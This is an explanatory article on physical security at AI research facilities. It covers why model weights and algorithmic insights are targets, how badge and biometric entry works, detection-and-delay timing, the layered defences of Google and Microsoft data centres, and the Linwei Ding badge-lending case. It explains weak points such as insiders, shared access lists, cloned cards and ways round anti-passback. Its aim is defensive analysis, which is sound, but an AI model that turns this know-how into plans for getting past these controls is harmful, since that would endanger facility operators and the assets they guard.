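# Physical access control at AI research facilities: badges, biometric readers, timed doors and the protection of model weights

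## What an access-control system protects and how its parts work

Physical access control limits who can enter a building, a room or a cage of computers, and records who did. Its tools are badges, readers, locked doors, cameras and guards, as in any large office. AI companies use them both in the offices where researchers work and in the data centres where the computers run, and a thief would look for different things in each.

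### What a thief could take, and where it is

The most valuable single object to protect is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fill, which the weights may reveal.

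Weights mostly sit on servers in data centres. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, in *Security*), who co-leads an industry group on the security of AI data centres, said that some were also on researchers' own computers and laptops, though she expected companies to reduce this. Access controls at a data hall do not protect copies kept elsewhere. RAND treats such extra copies (backups, leftovers from training, a file that a researcher meant to delete) as a separate route of attack. Its example, from outside AI, is the theft of a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people.

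Companies can encrypt weights, which makes the decryption key a target too. A frontier model takes up terabytes, while a key is only a short string of characters, so the key is much easier to smuggle out. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to extract a whole model from the faint electrical, radio or sound emissions of the machines that run it, because the data would leak too slowly for so large a file. A key is short enough that it could leak this way.

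Methods also need protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To benefit from the method, though, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them.

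Insights are found mainly in offices, in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Thiergart says an insight can be as small as a couple of lines of code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say one can be picked up from a brief conversation or a screen that someone happens to see. Physical security therefore has to cover meeting rooms, windows and whiteboards as well as server racks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about the more expensive protections, though not about whether to lock offices. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against foreign states.

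### Why encryption does not make the doors redundant

Physical access to the machine matters even when the weights are encrypted. A disk stolen from a rack is useless without the key, but a computer that runs a model has to decrypt the weights to use them, and authorised people have to log in to it. RAND's argument starts from these last two facts. An intruder who reaches the machine can leave behind a device or software that records a password or key when an authorised person next types it, or that runs with that person's rights. The intruder doesn't have to break the encryption, because an authorised person later unlocks it in the normal course of work.

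RAND cites a case outside AI in which attackers posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, and planted keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Cleaners, plumbers and repair crews matter because their work can take them into a room with a sensitive computer, even if the work has nothing to do with that computer.

RAND proposes that staff sweep the premises for unauthorised devices and that nobody bring personal electronics near the machines. At the strictest level, nobody may be alone with the machines. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production use.

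RAND found, though, that only about 12 per cent of more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States involved some physical element, and the definition of "physical" behind that figure may be looser than RAND's own. RAND still argues for protecting against both physical intrusion and hacking, because spending on one does not make up for gaps in the other.

### One entry, step by step

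NSI's *NCP 109.4 Code of Practice Access control systems* (2024), from a British certification body for security firms, describes an access-control system by its parts: equipment that recognises a credential, a lock or other release that works electrically, and, in some systems, central control or monitoring. The US military's building standard of 2006, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006) in the Unified Facilities Criteria, adds that the system should log every transaction and alert someone to unauthorised attempts. (The military's current edition, *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), dates from July 2025.)

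Before an engineer first enters a data hall, a security officer at an enrolment station gives her a badge and records in the system which doors it opens. When she arrives at the door, a normal entry runs as follows.

1. She holds her credential, here the badge, against the reader beside the door.
2. The reader picks up the badge's number and sends it to the controller, a small computer that serves one or several doors.
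3. The controller compares the number with its list of permissions. The badge must be active, and it must be valid for this door at this time; the product specification of Aiphone (2023), a maker of entry systems, provides for checks by hour, weekday and holiday.
4. If everything matches, the controller releases the lock for a few seconds.
5. A sensor on the door frame registers that the door has opened and then that it has closed.
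6. The system writes an entry in the access log, with the credential, the door and the time.

With a door sensor fitted, as Aiphone specifies, the system can tell whether the door opened after someone presented a badge. It can also raise an alarm when the door opens without a valid credential or stays open too long after a valid entry. Choosing how long to allow before the second alarm involves trade-offs. The sensor cannot count people, so if two walk through on one badge, a simple door contact registers one opening and the log shows one name.

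For exits, the door standard of the University of South Florida's St. Petersburg campus (USFSP) requires a motion sensor on the inside, which suppresses the alarm when a person opens the door to leave. This is convenient, but the sensor doesn't identify the person. Unless there is a second reader on the inside, the log records who came in but not when they left, so an investigator who wants to know how long someone spent in a room needs another source.

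Locks also differ in what they do when the power fails. A fail-secure lock, the type USFSP requires on its outer doors, stays locked, while a fail-safe lock opens. A fail-safe door therefore lets anyone in during a blackout unless the lock has a backup battery. A fail-secure door needs a mechanical release, such as a push bar, so that people inside can always get out, because trapping staff in a fire is worse than allowing a theft.

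### Factors, zones and escorts

A reader can check three kinds of evidence about a person, called authentication factors: something the person holds, something they know, or a part of their body. The Unified Facilities Criteria group the equipment the same way, into credential devices such as card readers, coded devices such as keypads, and biometric devices such as fingerprint readers. According to the criteria, card readers were the most common form of verification in 2006.

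Cards, codes and biometrics all fall short of proving who is at the door. A card's owner may have lent or lost it, and people can share a code and still use it themselves. A fingerprint or an iris is harder to lend, but a biometric reader compares patterns for similarity, so it sometimes accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one. Facilities therefore often combine factors at important doors, such as a card and a PIN, so that a thief who has one still lacks the other. Two cards count as only one factor, but a second card can serve another purpose. Aiphone's specification, for example, includes a mode in which the door opens only if a supervisor also presents a credential.

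Doors also divide a site into zones, each with a single list of people who may enter. A typical sequence runs from the street to the lobby, the office floor, the data hall and a locked cage within the hall, with a shorter list at each step. Zones limit how much of the building one lost badge or one dishonest employee can open. For the most sensitive zones, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list biometric readers and a requirement for two people or a team. People on no list, such as visitors and repair crews, enter with an escort, an authorised person who stays with them throughout. If the escort steps away to take a phone call, the visitor is left unsupervised, and the door readers do not detect it.

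### Detection, delay and response

Any barrier gives way to somebody with enough time and the right tools. Designers of physical protection, a field that grew up around nuclear sites, therefore measure a barrier by how many minutes it delays an intruder. Guards set out only once they know something is wrong, so the barrier has to hold the intruder from then until they arrive. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, calls this principle "delay after detection". *Access Delay*, in the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, explains that sites need this delay because they can rarely afford a guard at every asset.

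As a formula, suppose that an intruder has to get through a series of steps (fence, door, inner door, the theft itself) and that step $k$ sets off the first alarm. If $d_i$ is the time that step $i$ takes, the guards arrive in time only if

$$d_{k+1} + d_{k+2} + \dots + d_n > t_{\text{assess}} + t_{\text{travel}}$$

Only the delay that remains after the alarm helps the guards catch a thief. Suppose the remaining barriers and the theft take four minutes and the guards need five to arrive. The thief leaves a minute before they get there. If the company adds a barrier behind the first sensor that takes two minutes to get through, the remaining delay rises to six minutes and the guards arrive a minute before the thief can finish. The same barrier wouldn't help in front of the sensor, because the guards don't set out until the alarm goes off. If all the barriers are in front of the sensor, the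 alarm goes off just as the thief reaches the target.

The Unified Facilities Criteria of 2006 include a worked example with more realistic steps. The intruder climbs a fence (8 to 10 seconds), crosses open ground at ten feet a second, breaks through an outer door, window or wall (1 to 2 minutes), breaks through a hardened inner door (2 to 4 minutes) and works inside for 3 minutes. The criteria give a nominal total of 8 minutes 39 seconds, which matches the middle of each range plus the time to cross 600 feet of open ground. If guards take five minutes to respond, whether they arrive in time depends on where the first alarm is raised, even with the same walls and locks. If a sensor on the fence raises it as the intruder comes over, eight and a half minutes remain, and the guards have three and a half to spare. If the first alarm comes when the outer door gives way, six minutes remain, and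 they have one to spare. If it comes only when the inner door gives way, three minutes remain, and they are two minutes late.

The time needed to assess an alarm is easy to forget. When an alarm appears on screen, an operator has to look at the video and decide whether a person or an animal caused it. A five-minute assessment delays the response as much as five extra minutes of travel. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), the American nuclear weapons laboratory that did much of the early work in the field, states the rule as "no assessment = no detection". Sandia also calls for balance, meaning comparable protection along every path, because a hardened front entrance does not delay an intruder who comes in through the loading bay.

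The rule works rather well for bulk copying of AI model weights because the copying takes time. Sending one terabyte over a link of ten gigabits a second takes a little over 13 minutes, though stealing the disks is quicker. Planting a recording device or photographing a whiteboard may take seconds, and no realistic guard force can respond that fast. Protection against these threats has to come from keeping people out of the room and from sweeps that find planted devices afterwards.

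### Outsiders, insiders and the two together

The timing rule applies to outsiders, who have to break something to get in. Fences, locks, sensors and guards exist mostly to protect against them. RAND mentions a data centre in Chicago where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND adds that capable adversaries can anonymously hire local criminals instead of coming in person.

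An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it or is tricked or pressured into misusing it. *Threat Characterization*, a training module on nuclear security, lists managers, operators, security staff, service providers and visitors as potential insiders. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, treats insiders as a distinct problem because they can exploit their access rights. When analysts model an insider at a nuclear site, they set both the delay and the probability of detection to zero at every door the insider may normally pass. They treat the insider like anyone else only beyond those doors.

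Most of the hardware therefore does little to stop an insider. The remaining defences are the permission list, which determines how much of the facility the insider can enter without delay; the log, which is useful if somebody reads it; and rules that prevent people from being alone, such as two-person integrity, which requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in a sensitive area. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, including physical attacks, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Some insiders have motives other than money. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to American policy in Central America, and she spied for it from within the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Insiders may also not know whom they are helping, because a foreign service can pose as a campaign for openness or as a firm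 that pays people to try out a new product.

An insider can help an outsider get in by lending a badge, holding a door, or explaining when the guards change shift, while the outsider brings the skill or takes the risk. The weak point is that the person using a credential may not be the person it was issued to. A biometric reader makes it harder to lend a badge, a small interlocked space that admits one person at a time makes it harder to hold a door for someone, and a two-person rule requires the outsider to find two helpers. A camera at the door can show that a badge is not being used by its owner, if someone compares the face with the badge.

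## Google's data centres: layers from the fence to the disk

Google, which develops the Gemini models, builds its own data centres and has published a fairly detailed account of their security. *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security*, its current public page, lists six layers: the property boundary, a secure perimeter, building access, a security operations centre, the data centre floor and a "crusher room". Only four of these stand between the street and a server. Guards watch the other layers from the operations centre, and staff destroy old disks in the crusher room after they have been removed from the servers.

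### From the street to the server floor

Layer one is a fence with signs. Anyone can walk up to it without a credential, and Google describes no sensors there. *The 6 Layers of Google GCP Data Center Security*, a ServeTheHome article on a video tour that Google released in 2020, jokes that signs and fencing are an easy way to raise the number of layers. But people are unlikely to wander past a fence with signs by mistake, so guards have good reason to question a stranger they find inside it.

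Layer two has an anti-climb fence, a guard checkpoint, a barrier that can stop a fully loaded truck, thermal cameras with overlapping views, and round-the-clock patrols. Staff need a badge to get through. Wong (2020), a Google employee who visited a data centre, explains in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* that a gate must close behind one vehicle before the next can badge in. In a July 2024 security overview, Google Cloud also mentions laser beams that detect intruders but doesn't say where they are. Under the timing rule for guards, an alarm at this layer is more useful than one at the server floor.

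At layer three, the building entrance, staff pass several checkpoints, show a badge and have an iris scanned. Google's current page still lists iris scans here, while the 2024 overview uses only the term "biometrics". Each badge opens only the layers that its owner's job requires, so someone cleared only for layer two cannot enter layer three. Wong writes that at some points staff use a badge reader and then enter a circle lock, a tubular doorway that admits one person at a time and checks both badge and eyes. If a door stays open too long, the system alerts the guards.

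Deliveries take a different route into layer three. A truck needs prior approval to enter the loading dock, walls separate the dock from the rest of the data centre, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves. The dock needs these controls because new servers come in and old equipment goes out through it, and an intruder could otherwise use it to bypass the front entrance.

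Layer four is the security operations centre, which monitors the whole site. Its staff watch the cameras and sensors around the clock, all year, and work with the guards inside the building and on patrol outside. The room doesn't delay intruders, because they don't have to pass through it to reach a server, but the other layers depend on its staff to assess their alarms.

Staff reach layer five, the server floor, through what Google Cloud calls a security corridor, where they again need a badge and a biometric check. Google admits only approved employees in specific roles, which according to ServeTheHome means technicians and engineers who need to be on that floor. Metal detectors and cameras are meant to catch anyone carrying equipment out.

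The often-repeated figure of one per cent gives only a rough idea of how many people get that far. In 2016 eWeek, a technology magazine, reported that less than 1 per cent of more than 60,000 employees were authorised, or fewer than about 600 people. Wong's headline repeated the one per cent in 2020. Google's current page gives no share, and the 2024 overview says only that "very few" employees will ever gain access. A percentage of employees also leaves out contractors. Law Insider's *Access and Site Controls*, an undated copy of Google contract terms in a library of legal clauses, allows both authorised employees and authorised contractors to request access cards, with approval from their manager and the data centre's director.

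### Disks on their way out

Google tracks every disk by barcode from purchase to destruction. When a disk fails a performance test, staff remove it from inventory and overwrite its data with zeros. In its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, part of its contract terms, Google Cloud promises that at least two independent validators will confirm the erasure and that Google will log the result under the disk's serial number. Erased disks can go back into use. If staff can't erase a disk, they store it securely and then shred it.

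In the tour that ServeTheHome describes, staff pass disks through a two-way locker into the destruction room, where only people with specific authorisation work. This layer protects leftover copies of model weights, which RAND treats as a separate route of attack. A stolen disk should be of little use, since Google encrypts stored data and spreads it in pieces over many machines. Erasing disks still protects the data if there is a mistake in the encryption or a key leaks later.

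### Where Microsoft's description differs

Microsoft, whose cloud hosts OpenAI's models, has much the same sequence of fence, guarded entrance, biometric check and restricted floor. Its documentation differs from Google's mainly in what it says happens after a person receives access. Microsoft grants access only for a limited time, renews it only if the person still needs it, and reviews the whole access list every quarter. These measures guard against permissions that accumulate as people change jobs, which door readers cannot detect.

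Everyone who enters the server floor also goes through a full-body metal screening on the way in and out, and may bring only approved devices. The exit screening can catch a stolen disk, and the entry screening can catch a recording device like those the false janitors planted at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank. Cameras cover the front and back of every server rack, so an investigator can see which machine a person touched, whereas a door log shows only that the person was in the room. Microsoft keeps the recordings for at least 90 days unless local law differs, so investigators who start four months after a theft may find the door log but no video.

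Microsoft is also unusually open about its metal keys. Security officers audit the keys daily and keep them in an electronic cabinet that requires both a badge and a PIN. A lost key can mean changing the lock on a single rack or, at worst, the locks across the entire facility. A lost electronic badge is much easier to deal with because an administrator can cancel it immediately.

### The arithmetic of layering

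The case for layers rests on a simple multiplication. Suppose that a site has three layers and each detects 80 per cent of the intruders who reach it. (The figure is invented, since Google publishes no detection rates.) Of 1,000 intruders, 200 get past the first layer, 40 of those get past the second, and 8 get past the third. If $p_i$ is the share that layer $i$ detects, the layers together detect

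$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3) = 1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$$

or 99.2 per cent. Three mediocre layers seem to make one excellent barrier.

The multiplication works only if the layers are independent, meaning that an intruder who has got past one layer is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. An insider breaks this assumption completely. Take an engineer who has permission for the server floor and plans to steal from it. Her own badge and iris open all three doors, so each layer's chance of detecting her is zero, as in the models of insiders at nuclear sites:

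$$P = 1 - (1-0)(1-0)(1-0) = 0$$

Adding doors doesn't stop someone whose credential opens them. A better iris reader doesn't help either, because it only confirms their identity more reliably.

For outsiders the layers do count, but by less than the formula promises if they share a part that can fail. The contract terms in Law Insider's copy describe a single card and biometric system for a data centre, linked to one alarm. Suppose an administrator forgets to cancel a former employee's access, or an attacker adds a false name to the list of permissions. Every reader that relies on this list then lets the wrong person in. If such an error helps an intruder past all three layers in a share $c$ of cases, the detection rate becomes

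$$P = (1-c)(1-0.2^3)$$

If $c$ is 5 per cent, the three layers detect 94.2 per cent of intruders instead of 99.2 per cent, so about seven times as many get through. A fourth layer of the same quality raises detection only to 94.8 per cent. Detection stays below 95 per cent however many doors use the same list, so the money would be better spent on checking the list.

A shared database can also make it easier to revoke access. *Data Center Controls*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that an employee's access ends automatically when Amazon closes their record in its personnel system, so the company doesn't have to cancel their badge at each site. However, all the doors then also depend on the personnel system being correct.

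The guard room creates the same problem. Suppose the sensors are independent, but one operator assesses every alarm, and 10 per cent of the time the operator is distracted or has stopped taking alarms seriously. The site then responds to 0.9 × 99.2, or 89.3 per cent of intruders. Microsoft's control room supervisor, for instance, handles alarms from doors across the site, and the same monitoring system covers the card and biometric readers. Monitoring them together makes it easier to follow a person from door to door, but the site needs a way to notice when the supervisor misses something.

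### At the rack

Google plans for an attacker who has permission to be on the server floor. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (May 2024) describes the controls between such a person and a running machine. Google removes or disables unneeded ports, so that nobody can plug in a USB stick, and in some cases encloses the rack behind locked doors. Sensors report when somebody opens an enclosure, inserts a device or tries to log in.

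The systems can then respond without waiting for a guard. If a rack door alarm arrives together with a signal that someone has opened a machine, Google may treat this as a high-risk event. The programs on the machine can shut down sensitive services and wipe data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines. An automatic shutdown may be fast enough to stop tampering that takes only seconds.

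The rack is the first layer that the insider's badge doesn't automatically open. If its sensors detect 80 per cent of tampering, her risk of detection rises from zero to 80 per cent, still well below 99.2 per cent. The risk may be lower for a technician whose job is to open that machine, since an alarm during a planned repair looks routine. Google's overview mentions "task-based access control" at the machines, which presumably helps by tying access to a particular job.

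Google's conclusion that even an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" is too strong for what the document describes. The automatic response relies on signals from the port controls, the enclosures and the event detection, so it fails if an attacker avoids setting them off. Google gives no test results showing how often that happens.

Google Cloud encrypts traffic between workloads but exempts some high-performance ones whose traffic stays within the physical security layers at the data centre's edge, according to a June 2024 description of its infrastructure. Google doesn't name the exempt workloads. AI training would be an obvious candidate because it moves large amounts of data between chips, but Google doesn't say that it uses the exemption there. Exempt traffic relies on the fence, the doors and the racks for the protection that encryption would otherwise provide.

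### What outsiders can check

Google's public pages don't say how long its barriers delay an intruder or how fast its guards respond, so outsiders can't apply the timing rule to a Google site. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because those figures would also help an intruder, but other omissions are harder to justify for that reason. Google says that access logs and camera footage are available if an incident occurs, but it doesn't say whether anyone reviews the door logs before then. Its infrastructure description says that a second engineer must approve sensitive software operations. The 2024 overview describes no similar two-person rule for people working beside the machines on the server floor.

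Most of the remaining information comes from Google itself, with some outside checking. In a handbook for Japanese financial firms, for example, Google Cloud states that the same security measures apply at all its facilities in every country. Auditors test Google's assertions about its controls for a SOC 2 report, which Google Cloud says customers can request. AWS describes physical tests more concretely. Depending on the certificate, its outside auditors may review camera footage, observe entrances and try out the electronic access devices. Such an audit can establish that a door works as the company claims, but it doesn't measure the chance of catching a determined insider.

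### Rented buildings and rented machines

Many AI developers don't own the data centres they use, so responsibility for access control depends on what they rent. With rented space, the landlord usually runs the fence and the entrance, while the tenant owns the servers. Google rents space at some sites, where, according to its infrastructure description, it operates its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors, independent of the landlord's. This comes closer to the independence that the multiplication requires, because a mistake on the landlord's access list doesn't open Google's doors. If a smaller tenant relies on the landlord's readers for its own cage, the same mistake could open both the entrance and the cage.

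ServeTheHome points out that Google's large single-tenant sites avoid the compromises a landlord makes to serve several customers. In a shared hall, other tenants' technicians and their visitors may be authorised to walk past a developer's cage.

A developer that rents the machines as well gives up all control of the doors. Google's contract terms for Bare Metal Solution, a product that gives customers direct use of physical servers, make Google responsible for the servers' physical security and the customer responsible for securing everything else, including encryption, software access controls, monitoring and backups. In its ordinary cloud services Google does more, such as encrypting stored data by default, but the customer still has no say over who may enter the server floor. The terms do give customers under European data protection law a right to audit and inspect.

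The split also affects investigations. If someone copies weights from a rented server, the operator has the log of who entered the room, and the developer may have the only log of what happened on the machine. Someone has to compare the two to find out whether the person at the rack was the one who logged in. AWS says it compares physical and logical records "on an as-needed basis". A developer that wants this done routinely, or quickly after a theft, would need to arrange it with the operator in advance.

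## A badge scanned by someone else: the Linwei Ding case

Google compares door records with computer records at its offices. The US Department of Justice described the practice in its *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom a jury later convicted of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office building in California while Ding was in China. Google discovered this from camera footage about three weeks later.

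### A year of uploads

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He helped improve the efficiency of GPUs, the chips that many AI models run on, so he had permission to read confidential documents about the hardware and software. He didn't need to bypass any physical or digital access controls to see what he took.

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded Google documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded those from Google's network. Google monitored and logged certain outgoing data, and prosecutors say this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges concern these designs,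 not model weights.

The published totals vary because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 files, and the 2025 version mentioned more than 1,000. The government later gave a total of 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. Those 105 documents presumably make up the "more than two thousand pages" mentioned in the US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*. The announcement dates the theft from about May 2022 to April 2023.

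Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022, where he joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

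Prosecutors also say he signed seven per cent of Zhisuan over to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, in exchange for investment. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported in October 2026 that MiraclePlus denies having invested and that the US State Department had imposed sanctions on both companies.

### Three scans in December

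On Saturday 2 December 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the two companies.

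On Monday, Wednesday and Friday of that week, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building. The door log therefore showed Ding at his California office on Friday 8 December, the day he gave the investigator these assurances. He was still in China.

Google did not review the entrance footage until about 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The footage showed the colleague scanning Ding's badge. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. Google also suspended Ding's network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the year of uploads.

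By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January, and the FBI searched the house two days later.

### The verdict and what remains of it

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. They did not charge him for lending his badge, but used the loan as evidence that he had hidden his second career. The indictment refers to the person who scanned the badge only as "another employee". Prosecutors told the jury that this was Ding's former intern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

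Ding's lawyers answered that being a bad employee is no crime and that Google and the prosecutors were turning company rules into criminal law. They said that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell the documents. They also argued that Google had protected the documents too poorly for them to be trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, but the indictment describes access restricted to employees whose jobs required it.

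The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after deliberating for three hours. Only the seven theft convictions still stand. In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial. He wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

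On 20 August the judge overturned the seven espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Espionage under this law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding's uploads had ended by spring 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. At a hearing in June the judge had called it "a real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intention from his later conduct.

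On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports it as $2,500.

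The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What a badge proves

A log entry for a badge at an entrance on 4 December proves that the reader there received that badge's number. To conclude that the owner was at work, an investigator also has to assume that the card was genuine, that its owner was carrying it, and that whoever scanned it then walked in. Ding's card was apparently genuine, but someone else was carrying it.

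Card makers have put most of their effort into preventing copies. The simple proximity card, the oldest type still in common use, contains a chip that draws power from the reader's radio field and always replies with the same number, whichever reader it is. The controller checks only that number, so it can't tell a copy from the original.

Later cards also hold a secret key. One of the most successful, MIFARE Classic, was launched in 1994 and is now made by the Dutch chip company NXP. It used a cipher that its designers kept secret and keys of only 48 bits. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed that the cards could be cloned. About a billion had been sold worldwide, for public transport and office doors. The lasting fix was to replace them with cards that use a stronger, publicly tested cipher.

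Replacing cards and locks takes years. In March 2024 a group of security researchers published Unsaflok, a set of flaws that let forged keycards open hotel locks made by the Swiss company Dormakaba. The flaws affected more than three million locks in 131 countries. The researchers had told the company in September 2022, but when they went public only 36 per cent of the locks had been updated or replaced. The work was slow because hotels had to update or replace each lock and issue new cards. An office with a few hundred doors faces the same kind of work on a smaller scale.

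Modern cards use a method called challenge and response, which works in four steps.

1. The reader sends the card a random number $r$, the challenge.
2. The card combines $r$ with its secret key $k$ and returns the answer $a = f(k, r)$. The key itself never leaves the card.
3. The access-control system, which also knows the key, calculates $f(k, r)$ for itself.
4. If the two answers match, the system accepts the card and checks its permissions.

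The next entry uses a different random number, so a recording of an old answer is useless. An attacker would need the key, and a good cipher makes it infeasible to work out the key from the answers. A 48-bit key has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ possible values, few enough for an attacker with specialised computers to try them all. The 128-bit keys of current cards have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, too many for any computer to try.

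Some cards, including those of US federal employees, can use a pair of keys instead. The card signs the challenge with a private key, and the reader checks the signature with the matching public key. A thief who takes the reader apart therefore finds no secret that could be used to make a card.

These improvements help only if the company stops accepting the old cards. During a changeover, many readers accept both types so that nobody is locked out, and meanwhile a copy of an old card still opens the door.

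None of this would have made any difference to Ding's badge. A genuine card gives the right answer in anybody's hand.

### Checks that could expose a lent badge

The most direct check against badge sharing is a second factor that reads a fingerprint or an iris. A PIN would not be enough, because Ding could have told it to his colleague. The indictment mentions only badges at Google's office entrances, but the company describes iris scans at its data centres. A biometric check at every office door would add costs and delay thousands of employees each morning.

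Another check is anti-passback. After an entry, the system marks the badge as inside and won't open an entrance for it again until someone scans it at an exit. If an employee goes in and hands the badge back to a friend, the friend can't use it to enter.

Anti-passback needs readers on the way out, which many offices lack, and it causes trouble when people leave through a door that someone else is holding open. Some systems therefore only report a violation instead of refusing entry, or reset every badge to "outside" overnight. Anti-passback would have been a weak defence against the December scans because they were on separate days. If the colleague had also scanned Ding's badge out each evening, the system would have recorded three ordinary working days. If he had forgotten to, a system without a nightly reset would have refused the entry on Wednesday.

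A turnstile that counts people can also detect when two badges are scanned but only one person passes. This may happen when the helper works in the same building, because he has to scan his own badge to get in. The indictment doesn't say whether Ding's colleague scanned both badges together. A company could search its log for badges that repeatedly appear within seconds of each other, but most of the matches would be friends who arrive together.

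Google's comparison of door and network records is better suited to detecting a badge scanned while its owner is far away. The company collects badge times and locations, login network addresses, and two-factor authentication records in one database, where software and analysts look for signs of misuse. If an employee's badge is scanned in one place and their account logs in from another, the system raises what Google calls an "Impossible Location Signal" and notifies the security team.

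The indictment doesn't give the exact rule. A simple version would compare the speed that the two records imply with the fastest plausible journey:

$$\frac{\text{distance between badge scan and login}}{\text{time between them}} > v_{\max}$$

San Francisco and Beijing are about 9,500 kilometres apart. With $v_{\max}$ at 900 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, the rule would raise an alarm if the scan and the login were less than about ten and a half hours apart. Ding's upload from China on 2 December came about two days before the first scan, which implies a speed of only about 200 kilometres an hour. He could have flown home in that time, so these two records would not have raised an alarm, but a login from China on the day of a scan could have. Prosecutors don't say whether Ding logged in on those days, or whether the signal ever went off for him.

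The comparison also produces false alarms, because the registered location of a network address can be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 employees badge in on a working day and one in a thousand has a login that appears to come from another city. Analysts would receive 100 alarms a day, almost all of them false, and would need a way to choose which to investigate.

Comparing badge scans with travel records would be simpler. If a badge is scanned in California while its owner is in China, that needs explaining whether or not the owner has logged in. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for people travelling to China. But a check against reported trips depends on employees reporting them, and someone who has a colleague scan his badge is unlikely to report his trip.

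Looking at the person's face was the check that finally worked. A company can do this at entry if a guard's screen shows the badge owner's photograph at each scan. A guard at a busy entrance may miss a mismatch, but scanning someone else's badge is still riskier for a helper when a guard can see the owner's photograph than when the reader is unattended.

### Why none of them would have stopped the copying

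The main uploads ended on 2 May 2023, seven months before the first of the three scans. Ding sent the files over the network from his Google-issued laptop, using access he needed for his job, and even an iris reader at every entrance would have let him in.

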